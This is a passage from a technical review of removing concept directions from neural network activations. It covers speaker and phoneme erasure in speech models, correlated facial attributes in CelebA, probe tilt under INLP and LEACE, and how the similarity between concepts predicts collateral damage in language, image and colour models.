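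In *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026) extended this method to speakers outside the training data by fitting a linear map from activations to content. The map's error levelled off at around 50 speakers. They also split the speakers into groups with no members in common and estimated the content subspace from each group. Quadrupling the number of speakers halved the distance between the estimates, which matched the rate of convergence they had derived. "Content" here includes intonation as well as phonemes, but it can clearly be estimated from one group of speakers and applied to another, which is much less true of speaker identity.

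### Removing hundreds of directions

Naowarat and colleagues then fitted LEACE on 1,172 speakers. The averages for that many speakers can span all 768 dimensions, so the researchers could choose how many directions to remove.

| Directions removed | Speakers used for fitting | Speaker accuracy | Phoneme accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 79.9% | 87.8% |
| 40 | 40 | 54.4% | 87.5% |
| 40 | 1,172 | 39.7% | 87.6% |
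| 100 | 1,172 | 23.8% | 87.4% |
| 200 | 1,172 | 15.4% | 86.8% |
| 300 | 1,172 | 11.3% | 86.0% |
| 400 | 1,172 | 8.7% | 84.8% |
| 500 | 1,172 | 6.9% | 82.9% |
| 600 | 1,172 | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| 700 | 1,172 | 3.7% | 63.4% |

Fitting the same 40 directions on more people makes removing them more effective, without lowering phoneme accuracy. Removing 100 directions lowers speaker accuracy by 56.1 points in total and phoneme accuracy by only 0.4. The next 400 directions lower speaker accuracy by another 16.9 points and phoneme accuracy by 4.5. Going from 500 to 700 lowers speaker accuracy by just 3.2 more points but phoneme accuracy by 19.5. For each point of speaker accuracy removed, phoneme accuracy therefore falls by less than 0.01 points over the first 100 directions and by about 6 points over the last 200.

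Removing 500 speaker directions eliminates 65% of the dimensions, but phoneme classification keeps 94% of its accuracy above chance. In principle, 730 dimensions could be removed without any damage, because the differences between the 39 phoneme averages span at most 38 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy starts to fall well before 730 removals, so the later speaker directions must overlap with the directions that distinguish phonemes.

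Redundancy probably explains much of the resilience. A probe identifies phonemes with 57.9% accuracy from only 39 random directions, whereas a speaker probe reaches 7.5% from 40. After LEACE removes 500 directions, a phoneme probe is 82.9% accurate on what remains and 69.8% accurate on the removed subspace alone, so much of the phoneme information must be present in both.

After 700 removals only 68 dimensions remain, and the phoneme accuracy of 63.4% is not much higher than the 57.9% from 39 random directions. The steep loss at the end may therefore come mostly from running out of dimensions, and only partly from a link between phonemes and speakers. Removing 500 or 700 random directions would help separate the two causes, but Naowarat and colleagues used only small random subspaces. They also did not increase the size of the phoneme subspace, so nobody knows whether speaker information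 would survive an equally large removal of phonemes.

Some of the overlap may also arise because speakers read different texts. These contain phonemes in slightly different proportions, which affects each speaker's average activations. The first speaker directions should reflect real differences between voices, but later ones, along which voices hardly differ, could reflect the texts instead. One could check this by averaging each speaker's activations separately for every phoneme, weighting those averages equally, and fitting the subspace again.

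Text models have a similar trade-off. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) lets the user choose how many dimensions to remove when hiding a concept from both linear and nonlinear classifiers. Removing more dimensions hides the concept better but preserves less of everything else, and according to the paper, no single number is best in general.

### When incomplete removal looks like robustness

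Phoneme accuracy may stay high after a removal because phoneme information doesn't depend on the speaker directions, or because the removal left most of the speaker information in place. Removing the logistic-regression subspace for speakers lowers phoneme accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it also removes just 22% of the speaker probe's accuracy above guessing. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the network represents phonemes and speakers separately.

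Removing 200 directions provides much better evidence. It eliminates 84% of the speaker accuracy above chance, measured on people not used for fitting, but only about 1% of the phoneme accuracy above chance. Comparing the two percentages also helps distinguish a harmless removal from one that failed to remove the speaker information.

In *Eta-WavLM*, Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025) use a separate speaker-recognition network to summarise each voice, predict WavLM's activations from that summary and subtract the prediction. They describe the resulting activations as speaker-independent. When they used these activations to convert speech into one target voice, a speech recogniser's word error rate was 3.81%, compared with 4.56% for the original activations, so the removal evidently preserved the spoken content.

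However, a classifier that had to choose between ten speakers was still right 55.7% of the time, down from 82.3%. Guessing would give about 10%, so more than 60% of the accuracy above guessing remained. Ruggiero and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the speaker persist. Their method also subtracts the same vector from every activation in an utterance, which leaves the differences between sounds within that utterance unchanged, so it is unsurprising that the content survived. A more thorough removal might damage the content more.

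Face identity is another concept with no fixed list of classes. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) removed 192 of the 512 dimensions of embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They fitted the removal on photographs of some people and tested whether a linear method could match photographs of others. The method did little better than chance. The removal worked only slightly less well on a second dataset.

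This is more encouraging than the speech results, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. George and colleagues aimed for a threshold that would match only about one in 10,000 pairs of different people. At that threshold, the image models they studied revealed little about identity even before the removal, although CLIP revealed more than the others. Naowarat and colleagues' probe had examples of all 40 speakers and only had to pick the most likely one, so it could use much fainter traces. A removal that looks complete at a strict matching threshold could still fail the probe test.

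## Facial attributes that occur together: how correlated labels tilt the directions

In speech, the labels for speaker and phoneme were almost uncorrelated, but labels for facial attributes are often correlated. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, men wear most of the neckties and women wear most of the lipstick. The learned directions for such attributes overlap. Correlated labels alone can produce this overlap, even if the network represents every attribute separately.

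### How one concept gets into another's direction

Suppose a network adds a vector α to the activation when a face has attribute A, and a vector β when it has attribute B. These are the true directions, because α is what changes when A changes and B stays the same. A researcher who computes a mean difference compares all the faces that have A with all those that don't. If B is more common among the faces with A, part of β ends up in the result:

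a = α + (share with B among faces with A − share with B among the other faces) × β

If half the faces have A and half have B, the difference between the two shares equals the correlation r between the labels, so

a = α + rβ and b = β + rα

The averages for nurses and surgeons differed partly by gender for the same reason.

Now let α and β be perpendicular, both with length 1. Then a · b = 2r, and a and b each have a squared length of 1 + r², which gives

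cos(a, b) = 2r / (1 + r²)

Two perpendicular concepts therefore get a cosine of 0.2 if their labels have a correlation of 0.1, and 0.8 if the correlation is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 means that the two labels agree for three faces in four, which is not extreme.

To measure the damage to B itself, we can test on faces that differ in B but not in A. With equal noise in every direction and r = 0.5, removing the direction a reduces B's d² by 20%. Squaring the cosine of 0.8 between the learned directions would give an estimate of 64%. This overstates the damage because the correlation tilts each learned direction toward the other, so their overlap counts the correlation twice.

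With unequal strengths, the loss also becomes asymmetric. Let the true directions be (3, 0) for a strong concept and (0, 1) for a weak one, again with r = 0.5. The learned directions are

strong: (3, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (3, 0.5)

weak: (0, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 0) = (1.5, 1)

The cosine between the two learned directions is 5 / (3.04 × 1.80), or 0.91. The weak concept's learned direction is closer to the strong concept's true direction (34 degrees away) than to its own (56 degrees). The table shows how much of each concept's discriminability remains when the test holds the other concept fixed.

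| Removed direction | Strong concept's signal left | Weak concept's signal left |
|---|---|---|
| Strong concept's learned direction, (3, 0.5) | 16% | 99% |
| Weak concept's learned direction, (1.5, 1) | 55% | 83% |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, removing the weak concept's direction lowers the accuracy for the strong concept from 93.3% to 79.7%. Removing the strong concept's direction lowers the accuracy for the weak one from 69.1% to 68.9%. Removing the weak concept's direction also harms the strong concept more than it harms the weak one.

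The measured damage also depends on the test faces. On faces with the same correlation of 0.5, removing the strong concept's direction lowers the best probe's accuracy on the weak concept from about 75% to 64%. Most of this drop occurs because the probe can no longer use the strong concept to predict the weak one, since the weak concept's own signal is nearly intact.

Two recent experiments show the effect with the network held constant. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) computed steering vectors for ten concepts in a language model. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, a vector based on averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that topic. It scored 0.306 on a steering benchmark, compared with 0.565 when the examples had their natural mix of topics. Subtracting the topic direction from the skewed vector raised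 the score to 0.583.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without the outline of a microscope lens, a common artefact. They then added the outline to test images, mostly those of melanoma. As the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artefact's importance in a linear probe increased, up to 12% of the total for all concepts. The classifier was the same throughout, so the increase came entirely from the test data.

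### Forty attributes of celebrity faces

Erogullari and colleagues trained two image classifiers to recognise blond hair and computed a mean-difference direction for each of the 40 CelebA attributes in the last convolutional layer. They then compared the matrix of correlations between the labels with the matrix of cosines between the directions. In both matrices, attributes associated with women form one block and attributes associated with men form another. The directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" are also similar, while those for moustaches and makeup are roughly opposite.

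The formula predicts this match, but the labels may not be the only cause. A network trained on the same kinds of faces might also have learned to represent the attributes together.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, measured the damage from removing these directions. They used DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images, and found directions for 39 attributes, using up to 500 faces with each attribute and as many without it. This sampling balances each attribute but leaves its correlations with the others in place. A separate small classifier predicted the fortieth attribute, "male".

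| Type of direction | Highest cosine with another attribute | Ranking score kept after the most harmful removal | Accuracy lost by the male/female classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.82 | 82% | 15.3 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 93% | 0.35 points |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.17 | 97% | 0.02 points |

All figures are averages over the 39 attributes. The ranking score is how often a direction ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it. The last column covers only faces that lack the removed attribute, so a perfect removal would change nothing there. The loss of 15.3 points fits the example of the strong and weak concepts. Sex is probably a strong concept in these activations, and the mean differences for neckties or lipstick contain a large component of it.

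Probe directions overlap much less than mean differences do, because a probe for B treats variation in A within each class of B as noise. Suppose two perpendicular concepts both have d = 4 when tested with the other held fixed, and their labels have a correlation of 0.5. Their mean differences have a cosine of 0.8, but their best probes have a cosine of only 0.25. The advantage is smaller for faint concepts, and at d = 1 the cosine between the probes is 0.72.

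However, the probe directions may do little damage partly because they remove little, as in the biographies. Zaigrajew and colleagues also added watermarks to images, which made a classifier less accurate, and then removed the watermark direction. For two pairs of image classes, removing the support vector machine's direction left 39% and 69% of the watermark's harm, while removing the mean difference left 11% and 19%. Neither method did much to undo other corruptions, such as blur.

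Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) give the clearest evidence that correlation makes removal harder. In *MANCE*, they erased each of the 40 attributes from CLIP's embeddings. Their method moves each embedding in small steps until a nonlinear classifier no longer detects the attribute, using only directions along which similar real images vary. For each erased attribute, they checked the five other attributes whose labels were most correlated with it and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated was "wearing lipstick", with an absolute correlation of about 0.80.

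The limit was a one-point drop in average accuracy on five other attributes. The method stayed within this limit for 39 of the 40 attributes when the five were the least correlated ones, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. With a three-point limit, the numbers were 40 and 34. Each test set had only 300 images, so a one-point change for a single attribute could easily be chance, but the gap between 19 and 39 is too large to be chance.

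Some of this damage may again come from losing a shortcut, because a lipstick classifier can use a person's sex to improve its predictions. Avitan and colleagues did not test men and women separately. LEACE stayed within the limits for most attributes, but it left the erased attribute easier to detect.

### Making the directions perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues refit all 40 directions together with their penalty on pairs that are not perpendicular. They minimise

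(misfit to the activations) + λ × (sum of cos² over all pairs of directions)

The first term is smallest when each direction is the attribute's mean difference, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

In the two-concept example, this idea can recover the true directions exactly. The perpendicular pair of vectors closest to the learned directions (3, 0.5) and (1.5, 1), in total squared distance, is (3, 0) and (0, 1). Recovery is also exact for any strengths and any r below 1, provided the labels are balanced and the true directions are perpendicular. The lengths matter because rotating a longer vector by the same angle moves it farther. If both learned directions are first scaled to length 1, the closest perpendicular pair misses each true direction by 23 degrees. This improves the weak concept's direction, which was 56 degrees off, but worsens the strong concept's, which was only 9 degrees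 off.

On CelebA, the refitted directions became nearly perpendicular within 300 rounds of training, and the average ranking score ended only slightly lower. The average rose a little with a small λ and fell sharply with a very large one.

Individual attributes varied around the average. "Pale skin" gained the most, "young" lost the most and "black hair" hardly changed. In both the female and the male block, some attributes improved and others got worse. These changes describe how well each vector picks out its attribute, not interference. A lower score is not necessarily a failure, because if the old direction for "young" benefited from correlated attributes such as grey hair, a cleaner direction would score worse on photographs with the same correlations.

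Erogullari and colleagues then edited images by adding the "necktie" direction to a photograph's internal representation and having a generative model turn the result back into a picture. The original direction also added moustaches and eyeglasses, while the refitted one added a necktie with much less of either. The evidence is a few example pictures.

Their removal experiment used artificial attributes. They put a timestamp on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so a classifier for blond hair learned to rely on it. They also added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the timestamp's original direction made the classifier somewhat more accurate on images that all had timestamps, but much less accurate on clean ones. When they removed the refitted direction instead, it did well on both.

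The formula for a may explain why the original direction did so much harm. The timestamp's mean difference contains 0.4 of the box's direction, since the shares with a box are 50% and 10%. If 15% of the photographs show blond hair, as is roughly true of CelebA, the mean difference also contains 0.84 of the blond-hair direction. Removing the timestamp therefore deleted much of what the classifier was supposed to use.

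### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

A mean difference always includes correlated concepts. A probe could in principle avoid using them if the right feature is enough to predict the label on its own, but Kumar and colleagues proved that it may use them even then.

In a small example, each activation has two numbers, one for gender (positive for women) and one for profession (positive for nurses). The data contain three women and three men, and each man has the same numbers as one of the women, but with both signs reversed.

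| Person | Before | After removing the gender probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, nurse | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Woman, surgeon | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, surgeon | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Man, nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the first number separates the women from the men, and the closest people are 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies everyone correctly, but the closest people are 1.41 away. A support vector machine maximizes this distance, so training one produces the second probe.

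The proof generalises this example. If profession also separates the people closest to the boundary, giving it a small weight moves all of them further away. The other people are already far enough from the boundary that this weight does not make them the closest, and it hardly lengthens the weight vector. The gap therefore widens, so the probe that uses gender alone cannot be the one with the widest gap. Logistic regression approaches the widest-gap solution on separable data if trained for long enough.

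The last column shows the effects of removing the tilted direction. A female nurse and a male surgeon become identical. The nurse who was at (3, 1) now has a negative profession score, so a frozen profession classifier labels her a surgeon. That classifier ignored gender before the removal, but now its decisions depend on gender. Even a refitted linear classifier gets at most four of the six people's professions right. The new activations still contain some information about gender, so INLP would remove another direction, (1, −1), and everyone would end up at (0, 0).

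To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that could not rely on the unwanted concept, because it had the same value in all their training examples. Removing that concept should not affect them. In one test, the classifier had to detect number words in a sentence, and the unwanted concept was the sentence's length. But as INLP proceeded, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and it fell sooner when length and number words were more strongly correlated.

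On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task was to recognise contradictions, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Accuracy fell to chance at every correlation above zero. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%. The classifiers were frozen, so these drops in accuracy overstate how much information the removal destroyed. Still, a researcher who took any of these drops as evidence that the model relied on the removed concept would be wrong.

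Stopping early can also make a classifier rely more on the concept being removed. In the test with number words, when the two labels agreed for 80% of the sentences, accuracy began to drop after a few rounds. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a removal method doesn't make a classifier use the unwanted concept if it didn't before.

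Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for the same problem in ordinary photographs. For each of 148 objects, they trained a probe and collected images that it wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to tell these mistakes from other images without the object. Although the second probes were trained without any images of their objects, they detected them with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the originals. The mean cosine between the first and second probes was 0.62. Some of this similarity comes from the method, because the researchers had selected images with high scores on the first probe. But the probe for cars also responded to roads and vegetation, and did so much less after they subtracted the part it shared with the second probe. This supports their explanation that the probes had partly learned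 what tends to appear with an object.

### Estimating both concepts together

LEACE avoids the collapse that repeated rounds can cause, but it removes the mean difference a = α + rβ, which still includes the correlated concept.

A more direct correction uses the labels for both concepts. The two equations for a and b have the solution

α = (a − rb) / (1 − r²) and β = (b − ra) / (1 − r²)

With the learned directions (3, 0.5) and (1.5, 1), the first gives (2.25, 0) / 0.75 = (3, 0), which is correct. A regression that predicts the activations from both labels at once would give the same result, and it doesn't assume that the true directions are perpendicular.

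Rane and colleagues use joint estimation to measure which concepts a network relies on. When several concepts could explain the same variation, their method assigns it to the strongest one. They tested it on simulated images in which some concepts had no influence on the network. As these concepts' correlation with the influential ones rose from 0 to 0.6, their estimated importance increased by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but by a factor of at most 1.2 with joint estimation. Rane and colleagues argue that forcing directions to be perpendicular corrects only one of the problems caused by analysing concepts separately.

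In 2024, Holstege and colleagues developed a removal method that fits a probe for the unwanted concept and one for the main task at the same time, keeping their weights perpendicular. It repeats this to find further directions, and removes a direction only if that direction predicts the unwanted concept better than the main task. On CelebA, they removed sex, then trained a classifier for blond hair and tested it on images in which hair colour and sex were uncorrelated. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and hair colour.

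| Removal method | Labels agree for 50% of training images | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| INLP | 81.3% | 73.6% | 57.4% |
| LEACE | 82.5% | 72.9% | 59.6% |
| Joint estimation | 80.9% | 80.0% | 74.4% |

Joint estimation is about 15 points better than LEACE when the two labels agree on 90% of examples (r = 0.8), but the methods hardly differ when the labels are uncorrelated. SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues published a year later, also tends to help most when the two labels are highly correlated.

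LEACE also reversed the pattern of errors. Without removal, the classifier did best on people who fit the correlation in the training data, with 95% and 96% accuracy for the two groups, and worst on those who did not, with 69% and 55%. After LEACE, accuracy was about 60% and 63% for the groups that fit the correlation and over 85% for the others. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of features that Kumar and colleagues described. It is the same cancellation that left male and female nurses distinguishable after LEACE. Once α + rβ is removed, what remains of α equals −r times what remains of β. Sex therefore shifts the hair score in the opposite direction from before, which raises accuracy for people who don't fit the correlation and lowers it for those who do.

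### When the overlap is real

Neckties and moustaches are correlated in CelebA because of who wears them, since a necktie does not change a person's face. Other correlations come from the attributes themselves. A goatee is a kind of beard, and smiling raises the cheeks. Perpendicular directions for goatees and beards would imply that a person can gain a goatee without any change in beard.

Orthogonalising such directions makes them worse. Suppose two equally strong concepts have true directions with a cosine of 0.6, and their labels are uncorrelated. The mean differences already match the true directions. Making them perpendicular turns each one 18 degrees away from its true direction and removes the evidence that the network represents the concepts as related. *Spectral Superposition* notes that treating features as independent directions loses information when their arrangement reflects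 real structure. The overlap can also help the network, as it did for "December" and "Christmas" in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues.

As with the biographies, recomputing each direction with the other attribute held fixed distinguishes the two cases. For neckties, this means comparing people with and without a necktie, once among those with a moustache and once among those without, and averaging the two differences with equal weight. If the cosine with the moustache direction remains high, the overlap is in the network, and making the directions perpendicular would misrepresent the network.

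This comparison becomes unreliable when the correlation is strong. At r = 0.8, the correlation between "male" and "wearing lipstick", the sampling variance of the corrected directions is 2.8 times what it would be with uncorrelated labels and the same number of images. Hardly any photographs show a woman with a moustache, so the correction has to assume that a moustache would change a woman's activation in the same way as a man's. There are too few such photographs to test this assumption.

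A network can also turn a correlation in its training data into a real overlap between concepts, even when they are unrelated in meaning. Holstege and colleagues tested their method on MultiNLI with a BERT model trained further on contradictions, where the unwanted concept was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of a sentence. With 90% agreement between the labels, LEACE did better than joint estimation, with worst-group accuracy of 67.6% against 63.4%, the reverse of the result on faces. They suspect that BERT had merged the two concepts during the additional training.

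Whether to orthogonalise therefore depends on the user's purpose as well as the cause of the overlap. Someone who wants to add a necktie to a portrait without adding a moustache may prefer perpendicular directions even if the network links the two. Erogullari and colleagues' method allows a heavier penalty on chosen pairs, so a user could separate neckties from moustaches while only lightly penalising the overlap between goatees and beards. If the goal is to learn how the network represents these attributes, the user should correct for the label correlation first and leave any remaining overlap alone.

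## Does similarity predict the loss? Measurements on opinions, image classes and colours

The worked model predicts that, with equal noise, a concept keeps √(1 − c²) of its discriminability, where c is the cosine between the removed direction and the concept's mean difference. Checking this requires measuring the similarity between two concepts, removing one and measuring how much accuracy a classifier for the other loses. Researchers have mostly done only part of this, either computing an overlap without testing any classifier or measuring damage but comparing it with a different kind of similarity.

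### Sentiment, depression and politics

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared three concepts in five language models: sentiment, political leaning, and whether a sentence expresses depression. They fitted each concept on 100 pairs of short sentences with opposite meanings, such as "Nothing interests me" and "Everything interests me".

They represented each concept by a conceptor, a linear filter that preserves the directions along which the sentences' activations vary most and shrinks the rest. Along a direction with variance r, the filter multiplies the activation by r/(r + λ), where the constant λ sets how strongly the filter shrinks activations. With λ = 1, the filter keeps 90% of the activation along a direction with variance 9, and 9% along a direction with variance 0.1.

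To compare two concepts, they took the 20 directions that each conceptor preserves most and computed

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between A's 20 directions and B's 20 directions) / 20

The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. As in the worked model, it equals the average share of squared length that B's directions lose when A's subspace is removed. By Pythagoras's theorem, a vector of length 1 keeps a squared length of 1 minus the sum of its squared cosines with A's directions. The average of this over B's 20 directions is 1 − overlap.

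For example, suppose A's subspace is spanned by the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and B's by the first axis and the direction halfway between the second and third. Removing A deletes all of B's first direction and half the squared length of its second, so the overlap is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and B's directions keep 25% of their squared length on average.

The table gives the overlaps, averaged across layers. The last column gives the average overlap of two random 20-dimensional subspaces in the same model.

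| Model | Sentiment and depression | Sentiment and politics | Depression and politics | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.321 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.332 | 0.169 | 0.182 | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.318 | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.005 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.221 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.005 |

Removing either sentiment or depression would therefore leave 66.8% to 77.9% of the squared length of the other's directions. Removing political leaning would leave 81.8% to 96.5% of the squared length of the sentiment and depression directions. Sentiment and depression overlapped more than any other pair at all 168 combinations of model and layer.

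These figures describe geometry, not classifier accuracy. A conceptor's main directions show how the sentences vary, and only part of that variation separates opposite meanings. The rest may reflect topic or wording, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. Sentences such as "I feel great today" and "Nothing interests me" are both about the speaker's feelings, whereas the political sentences are about policies, so some of the overlap between sentiment and depression could come from their shared subject.

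An average over 20 directions also puts almost no limit on how much accuracy a classifier can lose. In Llama, the squared cosines between sentiment and depression add up to 0.318 × 20, or about 6.4. Removing depression could therefore delete six of sentiment's directions and part of a seventh, and leave the other 13 untouched. Assuming equal noise in every direction, a refitted sentiment probe would lose nothing if the difference between positive and negative sentences lay within those 13, and would fall to chance if it lay within the six deleted directions. If the difference were spread evenly over all 20, an accuracy of 97.7% would fall to 95.1%.

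The measure also cannot detect an asymmetry, because each concept has 20 directions and the overlap is the same whichever one is removed. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe depression and political stance as more complicated than sentiment, so they may need more directions. If they do, sentiment would lose a larger share than either of them, just as gender loses a larger share than profession.

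### Removing one image class out of a hundred

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) edited an image classifier so that it could no longer recognise one class, then measured how much accuracy it lost on the others.

Their method changes the network's weights instead of projecting its activations. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W. For the class to be removed, let Σ₊ be the sum of xxᵀ over its training images, and let Σ₋ be the same sum over all other classes. The method replaces W with

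W − WΣ₊(Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹

(with a pseudoinverse if the matrix has no inverse). For example, if a direction is an axis of both matrices, the edit deletes it when only the target class uses it, halves it when the target and one other class use it equally, and removes only 1% of it when all 100 classes use it equally. Projection would delete the direction in all three cases, so this method should do much less damage to similar classes.

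Kwon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a network that classified 77.8% of the test images correctly. The classes form 20 groups of five, with maples and oaks in one group and dolphins in another. The researchers removed each class in turn. Pairing each removed class with each of the other 99 gives 400 pairs within a group and 9,500 pairs from different groups.

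Accuracy on another class in the same group fell by an average of 0.80 percentage points, while the drop for classes in other groups was close to zero. Within a group, the drop rose steadily with the cosine similarity between the two classes' average inputs.

The test set has 100 images per class, so a drop of 0.80 points is less than one image. The result is informative only because it averages over many pairs. An average over all 99 remaining classes would have hidden the drop, since four losses of 0.80 points spread over 99 classes come to 0.03 points.

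For a choice between two classes with equal noise, a fall from 77.8% to 77.0% would correspond to a cosine of about 0.26. This is only a rough guide, because the network chooses among 100 classes and the edit is gentler than a projection. Kwon and colleagues describe the trend without fitting a formula, so their result supports the predicted trend but not its predicted size. They did not retrain the network after the edit, so this is a frozen loss.

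The formula implies that some pairs should be asymmetric. Suppose only classes A and B use a certain direction, and the sum of squared activations along it is 4 for A and 1 for B. Removing A would delete 80% of the direction, while removing B would delete 20%. The cosine between the classes is the same in both cases. An average over all ordered pairs cannot show whether such differences occur.

### The shape of the curve for colours

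In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) used a network small enough to show how damage changes with similarity. The network compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four numbers, scales these to a vector of length 1, and is trained to rebuild the colour from that vector. During training, they pulled red towards the first of the four axes, which needed labels for only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples.

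They then removed the component along that axis and measured the squared error in the rebuilt colours. Red came out as dark grey, with an error of 0.28. Lime and purple, each a quarter of the way round the colour wheel from red, had no measurable error.

The researchers measured how similar each colour is to red with a score based on hue, saturation and brightness, rather than a cosine. For bright, fully saturated colours, this score falls evenly from 1 for red to 0 for colours 90 degrees away on the colour wheel. Orange, at 30 degrees, scores 0.67, and yellow, at 60 degrees, scores 0.33.

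The error rose with the square of this score, with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). On such a curve, orange's error is about 44% of red's, and yellow's is about 11%. Fraser and Wielopolski chose this network from the 60 they trained, partly for its high R². The average R² over all 60 was still 0.95, so the pattern does not depend on that choice.

Simple geometry predicts that the loss grows with the square of the cosine similarity. If an activation of length 1 has a cosine of c with the removed direction, projection moves it by a distance of c, so the squared error in the output should be roughly proportional to c². For the same reason, a classifier in the worked model loses a fraction c² of its d².

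The curve was steeper when the researchers removed red by setting to zero all the weights that write to or read from its axis, so that the removal happened before the network scaled the vector to length 1. They also used a second design, with extra training to keep other colours away from that axis. The error rose with the cube of the score, with an R² of 0.98 in the chosen network and an average R² of 0.86 over 60 runs.

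Fraser and Wielopolski suspect that the rescaling causes the difference, and the geometry supports this. After the removal, the remaining vector has length √(1 − c²). Once it is rescaled to length 1, its squared distance from the original vector is 2 − 2√(1 − c²). The table gives the squared distances as percentages of their value at a cosine of 1.

| Cosine with the removed direction | Projection | Removal, then rescaling | Cube of the cosine |
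|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 40% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The distance after rescaling rises more steeply than a square, though it does not follow a cube exactly. Most language models also rescale activations before each layer uses them, so the relationship between cosine and damage may differ in those models too.

A similarity score chosen by people can miss an overlap in the network. For example, cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel and has a similarity score of 0 with it. But in the first design, setting the weights to zero damaged cyan about as much as red, with errors of 0.34 and 0.33. The network's directions for the two colours were apparently almost opposite, so their cosine was close to −1 and its square close to 1.

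An ordinary projection should have damaged cyan as well, but cyan survived in the experiment. This is probably because of a modified formula, given in the paper's appendix, that acts only on activations on red's side of the axis and subtracts a smaller fraction from colours less aligned with red. With that formula, the error should rise with roughly the fourth power of the cosine. The good fit to a square therefore supports a steep rise with similarity, but it does not establish the exponent for an ordinary projection.

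### Erasing horses without erasing donkeys

A concept may also occupy a region of activation space that a few directions can't describe well. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied how to stop an image generator from drawing one kind of object, such as horses, while keeping its ability to draw similar ones, such as donkeys. They define a concept's region as the set of activations produced by prompts that lead to images of that concept. The overlap κ is the share of the region of the concept being removed that lies within a fixed distance of other concepts' regions.

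Estimated overlaps ranged from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs. One erasure method, STEREO, almost completely prevented the generator from drawing the target, even from indirect prompts such as one about a jockey at a racetrack. But it also damaged neighbouring concepts, and the damage increased with the overlap. The score for preserving neighbours was 31.96 for castles and 1.81 for dogs.

The overlap predicts the order of the damage better than its size. For castles the overlap is only 0.27, yet the neighbours score 31.96, far below the average of 85.1 for a gentler method called SEOT. But SEOT left more of the target, with a recovery rate of 24.5 from indirect prompts, compared with 3.5 for STEREO. None of the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues tested both erased the target thoroughly and preserved its neighbours well.

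Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, γ limits how far the activations for other concepts move on average, and L is the most that the probability of producing the target can change per unit of movement. Activations in a shared region must move, because otherwise they would still produce the target. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.73/L for horses (κ = 0.81) and 0.24/L for castles. The bound is proportional to the overlap κ, whereas the prediction from cosine similarity depends on the square of the similarity.

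κ can differ depending on which of two concepts is removed, unlike the overlap between two 20-dimensional subspaces, but it does not predict which neighbour suffers more. Suppose the region for foals has a volume of 20 and lies entirely inside a region of volume 100 for horses. If these are the only two concepts, κ is 1 for foals and 0.2 for horses. Yet erasing foals disturbs only 20% of the horse region, while erasing horses disturbs the whole foal region. To predict the damage to a particular neighbour, we need the share of its region that overlaps with the target's.

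### Which cosine predicts what?

When the noise in the worked model was uneven, the cosine gave the right loss only after it was adjusted for the noise. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* how much such an adjustment can matter in a real language model. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in several domains, including definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, and tested each probe on the other domains.

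The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another domain. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations explained 98%. This weighted cosine resembles the noise-adjusted cosine for probe weights, but it uses the variation across all the test data rather than only within each class.

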